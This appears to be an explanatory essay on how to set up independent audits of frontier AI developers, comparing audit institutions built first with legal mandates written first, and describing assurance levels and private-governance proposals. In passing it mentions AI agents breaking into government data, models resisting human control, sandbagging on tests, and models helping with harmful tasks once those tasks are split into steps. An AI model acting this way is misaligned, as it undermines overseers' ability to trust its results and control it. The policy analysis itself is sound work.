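# Building independent audit institutions versus mandating compliance for frontier AI

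## What are the two approaches, and how do they differ?

In independent auditing of frontier AI, an outside organisation checks what a leading AI company claims and does about the dangers of its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, found that full auditing, as it defines the term, did not yet exist, although a growing field of partial outside assessments did. By the autumn, several US states had passed laws on outside checks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to take in evaluators with privileges close to an employee's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) links the interest in outside checks to a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into government data and external repositories.

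Governments and companies disagree about what would make audits of frontier AI last. The institutions-first approach establishes expert, independent audit bodies before detailed rules are written. The mandate-first approach starts with legal duties and expects auditors to emerge in response.

### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define these developers by the computing power used in training, by revenue or by spending. For instance, Illinois's law of July 2026 requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage and colleagues instead use capability, defining a frontier system as one that trails the best available by no more than a year.

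A safety framework is a document a developer publishes to explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had one in May 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of developers, the main steps are to set thresholds for extreme risks, measure the models' capabilities, and apply safeguards to reduce the risks.

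Suppose a company promises in its framework to test before each release whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the score crosses a set threshold, the company promises to hold the release until safeguards are in place.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers, on staff or from outside, might ask it difficult laboratory questions, or compare how far novices get on a task with and without its help. The result is a fact about the model, such as a score.

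In an audit, an outside party checks an AI company's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using information the public cannot see. The auditor reads the test logs, interviews the biosecurity staff and finds out who approved the release, but may never query the model.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company kept its promise or broke a law. This includes checking whether the company tested the version it released or an earlier one and, if the score crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards were live before the release date. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether keeping the promise would achieve much. The test questions may be too easy, the threshold too high, or the safeguards weak enough for a patient user to get around.

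A company can therefore pass a compliance audit even if its framework would not stop anyone. Illinois requires audits of compliance only. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends that limit on the ground that safety benchmarks are still contested. The two jobs also require different expertise. A large accounting firm could carry out the most modest compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe, but judging the biology requires biologists.

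People in the field use "audit" in different ways. Homewood and colleagues use it only for checks against legal obligations and call voluntary checks "reviews". Brundage and colleagues use it for both checking a company's claims and evaluating its practices, and they grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, objects to this kind of bundling. Producing facts about a model and weighing the evidence a company presents seem to him like different kinds of work, and he doubts that one organisation should do both.

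Because of this confusion, a legislator who writes only "audit" into a frontier AI bill may get a rule as narrow as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against one specific measure of bias. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, credits the law with results that people can compare across organisations, but considers it poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

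### Who can check, and what makes the check count

In debates about auditing, people tend to confuse the question of who has the skill to audit a frontier developer with the question of what compels the developer to submit to an audit and act on the result.

Most frontier safety expertise is inside the AI companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). No institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier AI at scale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

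A law can require developers to submit their models for testing without requiring anyone to act on the results. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which developers would have to submit their most capable models, before release, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the proposal, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Khan calls audits and disclosure the "detection layer" of such a regime and the rules on what follows from a failure its "consequence layer", and she argues that the first does not bind developers without the second.

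Crossing skill with legal force gives four cases.

| | The law compels the company | No law compels the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled outside checkers** | "Skilled person" reviews of UK financial firms | METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report |
| **Few or no skilled outside checkers** | Illinois's audit duty, as of 2026 | Most safety frameworks in May 2025 |

The clearest example of expertise backed by legal power comes from finance. Kalkar and colleagues describe how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a regulated firm to undergo, and pay for, an independent expert review of its activities.

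METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had expertise but no legal authority when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels. Such assessments were voluntary, so a developer that disliked one could decline the next.

Illinois has mandated audits before qualified auditors are available. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, and the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Khan wrote in June 2026 that there was no meaningful pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI. The eighteen months between the governor's signature and the first audits may be enough to train some.

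In May 2025, most frontier AI frameworks used neither approach. Homewood and colleagues name Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42 as two companies that had committed to outside compliance reviews by then. For most of the other companies, outsiders had to rely on what the company said about its own compliance.

### The two approaches at their strongest

Supporters of building audit institutions first argue that nobody yet knows what a good safety standard for frontier AI looks like, and that finding out will require working closely with the models. A detailed rule written today would fix today's guesses in law. Well-paid experts with continuing access would learn from every audit, and standards can be based on what they find, so the first money and effort should go into the bodies that employ them. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argues along these lines in Hyperdimensional's *What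 Should Be Done*, where he warned in mid-2026 that a government safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. He discloses that OpenAI was about to employ him and that he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed audit bodies. He also grants that the auditors he proposes would at first only check a company against its own framework.

The case for mandating compliance first is that a company that can refuse an outside check can also set its terms, including what the outsider sees, how long she has and what she may publish. Companies are least willing to cooperate voluntarily when a check threatens to harm their interests. A legal duty can guarantee access, put the same burden on competitors and penalize companies that ignore the result. Once companies have to buy audits, people will also train to provide them. NYU Stern's researchers expect the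 Illinois law to have this effect and spur the development of expertise, standards and methods. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a compulsory review before public release, covering any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States.

The two approaches rest on different guesses about whether the pressure on labs to be audited or the skill to audit them will develop on its own. Ball expects labs to face pressure to earn a trusted certificate even without a mandate, because large corporate customers and insurers would avoid an uncertified lab. The mandate-first side expects auditors to develop the necessary skill once the law creates demand for it. Nobody has yet been able to test either guess on frontier AI.

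### Why most proposals mix them

Almost no one favours one approach alone. Ball would have the government license the auditors, and he would let it either require the largest labs to be certified or reward certification with a safe harbour, which gives the holder legal protection. Brundage and colleagues want auditing that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", and AVERI, the audit institute that launched with their paper as its founding framework, endorsed the Illinois bill. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

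Some people who want stronger oversight are also cautious about mandates. Kalkar and colleagues warn that mandates without sound institutional design leave oversight open to capture, where overseers serve the interests of those they oversee.

California's laws combine elements of both approaches. Its 2026 laws make AI auditors register and let some earn designation as independent verification organisations, but do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the state's earlier transparency law as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. The reasoning is that premature rules entrench ineffective policies and late ones leave people exposed, so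 a first law should produce evidence for later ones.

The remaining dispute is about emphasis, where money and political effort should go, and what should come first, and the wrong order can do real damage. Khan reads OpenAI's proposal as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, because Congress could cancel the state laws in a single vote, while the test methods and certified assessors meant to replace them would take years to build.

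She estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she thinks experts, whom industry pays better, will run short before computing power does. Audit bodies would be recruiting from the same few people. Khan asks whether a private audit profession is worth building for roughly five frontier labs when government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and with more independence. Direct government assessment doesn't fit neatly into either approach, and it deserves more attention than it gets.

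Political effort is also limited. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Senator Maria Cantwell, likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for independent audits before release and enforceable federal standards. Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) lists the obstacles, including a presidential veto and the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Sponsors who can hope to pass only one bill have to choose what to include in it.

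### Three tests of lasting safety

Both camps say that their arrangement would hold up over time. Three tests make that claim concrete.

**It finds failures that the company would not have reported.** In the running example, the auditor discovers that the biological test ran on an earlier version of the model. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found safety problems in pre-release testing, which developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders notice problems, but weaker evidence that they find ones the company would not have reported, because the developers were cooperating and might have found or disclosed the faults themselves.

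The value of an audit depends heavily on the assessor's access. Kalkar and colleagues quote the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" to describe the work of an assessor who sees only what the company chooses to show. They would make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. Buck sees a drawback in marking companies down for secrecy. When the ratings site AI Lab Watch scored Google poorly on security because it disclosed little, some Google DeepMind staff thought the rating less credible.

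**It changes what the company does.** Bogen has seen companies brush aside problems that assessments identified. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The pre-release fixes count in favour of voluntary testing, but delaying a release costs the company far more than a fix, so delays are a harder case. Homewood and colleagues list three options after a finding of noncompliance: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas.

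**It keeps working when the technology, the company's incentives or the government changes.** The technology changes fastest. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep adjusting their systems. Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates models, adds that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Incentives can change too, and a developer that welcomes an assessor while it leads the field may become less willing when a rival is about to overtake it.

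Governments also change their minds. Ball recounts that senior officials fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's Mythos model. By November 2026 the agency had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its second since it began as the US AI Safety Institute. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will question the agency's capacity and independence. After such a year, depending on one federal agency looks fragile, and state audit laws offer only partial protection because Congress can override them.

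## What would an audit of a frontier AI developer check, and how far could it be trusted?

Brundage and colleagues include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition of a frontier AI audit. They also want the auditor to judge a company's practices against relevant standards. If the auditor only verified the company's claims, the company could pass by claiming almost nothing, such as truthfully saying that it thought about safety before a release.

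The standards for an audit can come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Where they lack detail, a lot depends on the auditor's judgement.

### What the auditor would look at

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk. Intentional misuse means using a model to do harm, such as running cyberattacks, building weapons or committing fraud. Unintended system behaviour is anything a model does that its developers and users did not want, from deleting important files to resisting human control. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of models, research or customer data. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from how people and models interact, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

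California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover the social harms, so an auditor who checked only against those two laws would have no reason to check whether a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to hurt themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly covers the social harms and fully covers the other three categories.

To test their list, Brundage and colleagues compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a log of reported harms. The list covered every incident except those that involved no frontier system or did no very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list fits today's harms, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a log of past incidents cannot include a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

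Most outside assessors so far have tested individual models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company that built it. They call this an abstraction error.

A developer runs many models, including research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might clear the public chatbot while engineers are giving a riskier, unreleased model access to the company's servers. The company might also loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the tests, which changes the risk even though the model is the same. Combining safe components can create an unsafe system, as when a model refuses a harmful request in a chat but helps with it once software breaks the job into small steps.

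An auditor can also misjudge a company's security, because the company may guard its public product well and its research servers badly. Thieves who copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without the company's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

Auditors would examine the company's models, computing hardware, and decision-making. If the company cannot account for how it used its chips, it may have trained an undisclosed model. Interviews can show whether the people who approve releases really have the power to block them.

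### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues estimate the time, staff and money an audit would need at each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Time | Who does the work | Rough cost | When feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
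| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors and many subcontractors | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
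| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system. She can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block certain questions and answers. She learns about the company from an organisation chart, some documents, signed statements and interviews with key staff. She takes the company's word for most of the rest, so she would miss an undisclosed model or a policy that employees ignore. She might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not count this as an audit.

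An auditor at AAL-2 takes less on trust because she samples the evidence herself. She reruns some of the company's tests, reads records of release decisions and past incidents, and interviews people in safety, security, policy and product teams. She checks that the model she is testing is the one customers use, and looks for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. These checks should catch carelessness, or a company that reports only its best results. She can say that she reproduced those tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release rules. She still assumes that her samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. This level corresponds to "reasonable assurance" in financial auditing.

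Auditors at AAL-3 can look at anything. They stay for years, inspect every model's weights and training data, read internal messages about safety and review major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring alerts them to changes, and a certificate is no longer valid once something important changes. The audited company is not allowed to pay them, so others must fund the work. The auditors could report that the company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. That finding would assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

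Auditors at AAL-4 assume that the company will cheat if it can. They inspect data centres at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and rely on cryptographic records that the company cannot secretly alter. Informants can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues envisage using such audits to check, for example, an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other. The auditors could establish whether a company had kept to agreed limits, even if it tried hard to hide a breach. A new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in the cryptography, could still fool them.

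As of January 2026, only a few very recent assessments had reached AAL-1. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. In deeper pilots, companies also shared some internal documents, and either a model's reasoning or versions of the model without safeguards. They also allowed one staff interview.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example companies whose systems came within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

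The AAL-1 baseline fits poorly with their own argument about whole companies. An auditor at AAL-1 learns little about internal models or about security beyond the system she is studying, so she can easily make the abstraction errors they warn of. AAL-2 is a much better target for companies whose failures could be catastrophic. Getting access and finding qualified people will probably be harder than paying for the audit. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois's audit law, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

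### One claim at two levels

An invented example shows how much the level matters. Suppose a company says, "Our security keeps organised criminals from stealing our model weights."

The auditor first has to establish which models the company's claim covers, whether it includes copies in a customer's data centre, and whether "organised criminals" includes a gang that bribes an engineer. The company has left out foreign intelligence services, which are harder to stop, so her report won't cover them either.

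At AAL-1, the auditor's access to the model is of little use, because asking a model questions reveals almost nothing about how the company stores it. She works mainly from documents, asking for the security policy, a list of where the weights are stored, a description of who can copy them, and any certificates from outside security reviewers. The head of security also signs a statement and gives her an interview.

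If the policy requires two people to approve every copy and the written procedure requires only one, she will notice. If both documents require two but engineers share a password to save time, she probably won't. She has not tried to break in, and she has no way of knowing whether the list of storage sites is complete. Her opinion might read:

> In a three-week review of documents and two interviews, we found nothing that contradicts the company's claim about Model X. We did not test its security controls. We relied on the company's own list of where it stores the weights.

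The auditor has said only that the company's account is consistent, though a careless reader could take this to mean that the weights are safe.

At AAL-2, the auditor can find out whether the controls work. She asks for access logs, staff permissions and records of past incidents. She samples occasions when someone copied the weights, looks for the approval for each, and checks whether former staff can still log in. She talks to the researchers who use the weights every day, since they know the shortcuts. A security firm, working as her subcontractor, tries to break in under agreed rules.

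Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list tests of this sort, including a review of attacks that the company detected and blocked. They also give a sample finding in which a company deleted incident data under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate. If the auditor found the same problem here, she could not tell whether an old alarm had been a real theft. She might write:

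> From March to June, we tested the controls over the weights of Models X and Y at two of the company's five storage sites. The controls worked as the company describes, except that it deleted some incident logs too early for us to review them. Our testers used methods typical of criminal groups and did not obtain the weights. We assume that these two sites are representative of all five and that the company hid nothing relevant from us.

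She should add that the opinion lapses if the company moves the weights or changes who can reach them.

This opinion is far more useful, but it still leaves much uncertain. The auditor did not visit three of the sites, the company may hold undisclosed copies, and an engineer could still carry the weights out on a USB stick. A successful break-in would have shown that the defences were weak, but the failed attempt shows only that one team could not get in during the time it had. An auditor at AAL-3 could inspect every site and trace every copy that the monitoring detects, but she would need the methods of AAL-4 to rule out a copy that managers had carefully hidden.

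Auditors also have no agreed measure of how hard testers must try before they can stand in for organised crime, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same company.

### What is missing

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that much of what their plan requires does not exist yet. To check the auditors, they propose a nonprofit overseer modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of public companies in the United States. It would set standards, withdraw credentials from bad auditors and perhaps ask a second team, with the same access, to repeat an audit. Its standards would have to be firm enough that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, but flexible enough to keep up with a technology that changes within months. Flexibility also matters because companies can learn to satisfy a rigid checklist without becoming any safer.

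The field also needs many more auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation scheme with specialisms such as biosecurity, training for academics who already have many of the technical skills, and partnerships between large accounting firms and small specialist groups. Auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, and a company could sue over a finding that hurt its share price, so auditors might sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most useful. Brundage and colleagues would give legal protection to auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as the auditor or the developer, or both, could still be held liable when something goes wrong.

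The weakest point of any voluntary audit scheme is that developers may not join it. Large customers may prefer audited models, but some developers hardly sell to them, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Most of Brundage and colleagues' paper is about building an auditing profession, but they doubt that the market alone will make every developer hire auditors. They want governments to require audits when buying AI for sensitive work such as defence and health, and to settle quickly which AI harms insurers may exclude from their policies, so that companies know which risks they must bear themselves. They also discuss legally requiring audits of all companies above a threshold, but don't settle which standards to use.

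The techniques for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also immature. The auditor has to show that a company has hidden nothing, which is much harder than checking what it has disclosed. An auditor could account for the company's computing power and look for gaps large enough to hide a training run. Another approach is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, but it is not yet efficient enough for practical use at scale. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that lets both sides keep their secrets during an evaluation, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

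Giving auditors access creates a security risk. An auditor who checks whether thieves can reach the weights has to learn where the company keeps them and how it guards them, and that information would help a thief. Companies can lower the risk, but not remove it, by vetting auditors, splitting sensitive information among them or having them work inside the company.

AVERI works on these gaps but does not offer audits as a regular service. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". Its staff work on standards, tools and policy, and it plans some pilot audits to show that the idea is practical.

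The tools include BenchRisk, which rates the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and publish the rating without revealing the questions. AVERI staff also helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Brundage calls this standard an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one that settles practical questions, such as when companies should open their training records and whether auditors should use company laptops.

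### Checking from inside the company

A company can also set up a permanent internal audit team to examine how it manages its risks. The team reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it checks. Listed companies and banks have long had such teams. The EU's Code of Practice gives frontier developers a reason to consider one, because it requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board, though they can choose who does the work.

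Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors start with a risk, trace the ways it could happen and test the controls along each path. For the theft of model weights, those controls would include access permissions, monitoring and the company's response to a break-in.

The auditors would also have to decide how often to audit. Other industries usually audit high-risk areas yearly, but major AI models appear about every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual reviews for things that change slowly, such as board oversight, and quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an unexpected problem. Automated checks could monitor fast-changing technical controls continuously.

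Security is the best argument for an internal team. Its members can study the most sensitive systems without any data leaving the company. They also learn how people there actually work, and can check months later whether anyone fixed the problems they found. In the invented example, the internal team could check all five storage sites, while the outside auditor could check only two.

Gomez and colleagues see most promise in a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit brings in outside specialists. The company could let only its own auditors see the most dangerous material, which would protect secrets but leave the specialists relying on what those auditors tell them. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example of this method. METR worked mainly from the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect the underlying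 sensitive evidence directly. A mixed team could therefore require as much trust from outsiders as an audit at AAL-1 does.

Internal auditors can also be too close to the work. The people with the right skills may come from the safety team and end up judging controls they helped design, unless the company makes them wait before they audit their old department. They may also accept good paperwork too easily. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, yet it left known security holes open and attackers used them. A team that reviewed only the documents could have missed those holes.

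Internal audit can replace much routine checking, and an outside auditor could use its records after testing a sample of them. But internal audit cannot give customers, regulators or the public an independent opinion. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal teams independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. These teams report to management and the board, so if the board accepts a serious weakness, people outside the company may never hear about it.

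## Why build audit institutions before writing detailed rules?

A legislature can order companies to make their AI safe, but somebody then has to decide what counts as safe, how to measure it and how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that neither governments nor industry have managed this, and that a new kind of institution could. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such an institution would regulate.

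The EU's AI Act requires companies to find and reduce risks of harm, and the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends the same. Neither defines an acceptable level of risk or a way to measure it. The EU relies on private standards bodies to fill in the details, but so far they have mostly written management procedures. One international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to adopt a policy on responsible AI, choose objectives such as fairness, and keep records, but it lets the business decide what fairness means and how to test for it.

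Hadfield and Clark don't think better standards bodies would solve the problem. Deciding how much danger to accept in exchange for a useful product is a political choice, and most of the people on the technical committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards. The public also has to pay to read many of these documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

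China's standard for generative AI shows that a government can write a detailed rule quickly. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Developers know exactly what they have to do, but as Hadfield and Clark point out, nobody knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of the systems. A company can also train its model to pass a question bank, and a high refusal rate is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone through months of work on a weapon.

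### Regulatory markets, step by step

Hadfield and Clark first published their alternative as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), almost three years before ChatGPT was released. The government would decide what regulation must achieve, and licensed private regulators would work out how to achieve it. In their most detailed example, the danger is that terrorists could use a model to make a biological weapon, and the private regulators are red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find out what harm it can do.

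1. The government sets the result it wants. A red-teaming company would have to justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers cannot use the model to get closer to a biological weapon than they could without it.
2. The government announces when licensing will begin and appoints a panel of experts to assess the applicants. The panel decides what "high confidence" means in practice and revises its view as it sees more tests. It may eventually add specific measurements to the general principle.
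3. By a fixed date, every frontier developer has to sign a contract with a licensed company and pay its fees. The developer chooses the company and can switch to another.
4. The licensed company writes its own requirements, builds its own testing tools and monitors the developer. The government can authorise it to collect fines.
5. The government audits the results that each licensed company achieves. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or withdraw it.

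The licensed companies would compete on price and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete by being lenient, because they must all achieve the same result.

Hadfield and Clark want a market because they think regulation needs investment and invention on the scale of AI. Researchers at Georgetown University calculated in 2024 that about 2 percent of AI research concerned safety. If developers had to buy oversight, investors could make money from better ways of providing it, and engineers could leave AI companies to start regulatory ones. The government would also have less to supervise, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

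This proposal still relies on a mandate. The government requires developers to buy oversight, sets the required results and punishes failure, leaving only the methods open. Hadfield and Clark therefore support building institutions before writing *detailed* rules, but they don't expect the institutions to work without a legal duty.

The scheme works best where failures are common enough to count. With self-driving cars, the government could compare accident rates and withdraw a licence from a regulator whose clients crash too often. It can't judge red-teaming companies this way, because that would mean waiting for biological attacks to happen. It would have to rely on the panel's opinion of the tests, and the panel would need to know what good tests look like, knowledge that Hadfield and Clark say governments lack. The panel might learn this faster than a legislature could, because it would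 see many tests and could change its mind without passing a law, but government appointees would still have to solve the hardest problem, which is judging whether the tests are good.

The small number of developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and has to fear losing some of them. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. Five companies could not support many regulators, and a government would save little effort by supervising five regulators instead of five developers.

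They also admit that governments would still need their own technical experts, enough money to check the regulators and the will to withdraw licences. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning of what happens when a government delegates checks and fails to supervise them.

### Ball's private governance

Dean Ball's proposal draws heavily on regulatory markets but lets developers decide whether to take part. In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that governments should generally avoid pursuing objectives they cannot define. He also argued that constitutions deliberately make governments slow and predictable because governments can imprison people and seize their property. A private body has no such powers, so it can safely change its rules as it learns. Ball quotes President Calvin Coolidge's remark that real reform ends with a law rather than beginning with one.

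Ball (2025) turned this into a design in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies that are independent of industry and have technical and legal credibility. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its member companies once a year. Members would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could investigate the private bodies and withdraw their licences, but could not write broad rules of its own.

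Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a careless body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company the body had certified. On Hyperdimensional, Ball gives the example of two invented developers certified by the same private body. The body quietly lets one of them skip an expensive defence against a known attack, and thieves steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. The body loses its licence, so the other developer loses its protection too, although it did nothing wrong. That developer can look for a new body, but it would have been better off avoiding a lax one from the start.

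The penalty is severe enough to get a company's attention, but it may be too severe to use. If every large developer had joined the same body, the commission would have to strip the whole industry of protection at once, so it might prefer to overlook a failure.

Ball has several objections to a single government regulator. Regulated companies often influence their regulators, and he thinks other groups would try too. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a central agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that protect that income. Congress also neglects agencies it says it supports. Both parties have often backed export controls on AI chips, yet the bureau that enforces them has been short of money and uses outdated computer systems. AI companies may also be more willing to share secrets with a neutral private body than with an agency that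 could use the information against them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its members to share safety information.

These are reasonable worries, but a private body would face some of the same pressures. Many of its experts would come from the AI industry and might own shares in the companies they check. Ball suggests that these experts sell their shares, that recent industry employees stay off the boards, and that the law limit the proportion of staff with industry experience. Such a limit would protect the body's independence, but few people can do the work, and the body would be able to hire fewer of them.

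### What changed by 2026

Ball restated his case on Hyperdimensional in mid-2026, after the Trump administration started controlling the release of frontier models. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears and appeared to be limiting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies. According to Ball, nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and even the officials didn't seem to know. He expected them to keep refusing general releases until they had a standard that made them feel safe.

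This episode is the best recent evidence for the institutions-first approach. The government had plenty of power over developers but could not tell them what a safe model was. However, the episode doesn't show that a private body would have known. It is also better evidence about an improvised system of approvals than about a law that sets out duties, deadlines and a right to appeal.

In Ball's new version, specialised bodies would each check a different risk. One might handle cyberattacks, another biology, and a third the way a lab uses its own models to build better ones. They would start with the labs' existing safety frameworks, which Ball considers the best drafts available, and AI tools could help them audit continuously. After a few years, either the auditors or a government agency could write the official standards. The national security agencies would still test models for the threats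 they understand best, such as foreign hackers.

Ball was already a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the 2025 paper. OpenAI, his future employer, could benefit from several parts of his plan, including the legal protection and the freedom to choose an auditor. These ties don't make his arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check his claims against evidence from people with less at stake.

### How far the arguments go

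Legislators do not need years of research to require that a company test the version of a model it releases, keep its security logs or report a serious accident. The claim that nobody can write a good safety standard yet is convincing for harder questions, such as how many biology tests a model must pass before its release, but much less so for simple requirements like these. Uncertainty about the best standard is therefore a good reason to pass a short law rather than wait. Delay is also riskier in this field than in most, since some mistakes companies might make in the meantime could be irreversible.

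Auditors would probably learn a lot by working inside the labs, but it is less clear that they would share it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Public vs Private Bodies* that private organisations with the best access may have no incentive to share what they find, citing the financial auditors in the Enron scandal and oil companies that researched climate change. An audit firm may keep its knowledge of good safety practice private because it can sell it. A licence could require the firm to publish its methods, but rivals could then copy them, which would weaken the market incentive that Hadfield and Clark rely on.

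Stein and colleagues also found the opposite order in aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity. Government staff inspected companies until they could write standard guidelines, and private auditors took on more of the work later. Building expertise before detailed rules made sense in these industries too, but much of that expertise was in public agencies.

Ball argued in 2026 that auditors would need salaries far above government pay scales, large amounts of computing power and the freedom to buy it quickly. Yet in a footnote to his 2025 paper, he conceded that the UK and US AI Safety Institutes had by most accounts hired able people, and he left recruitment out of his list of problems unique to government. The political trouble at CAISI since then strengthens his case about the United States, but it doesn't show that governments in general cannot do this work.

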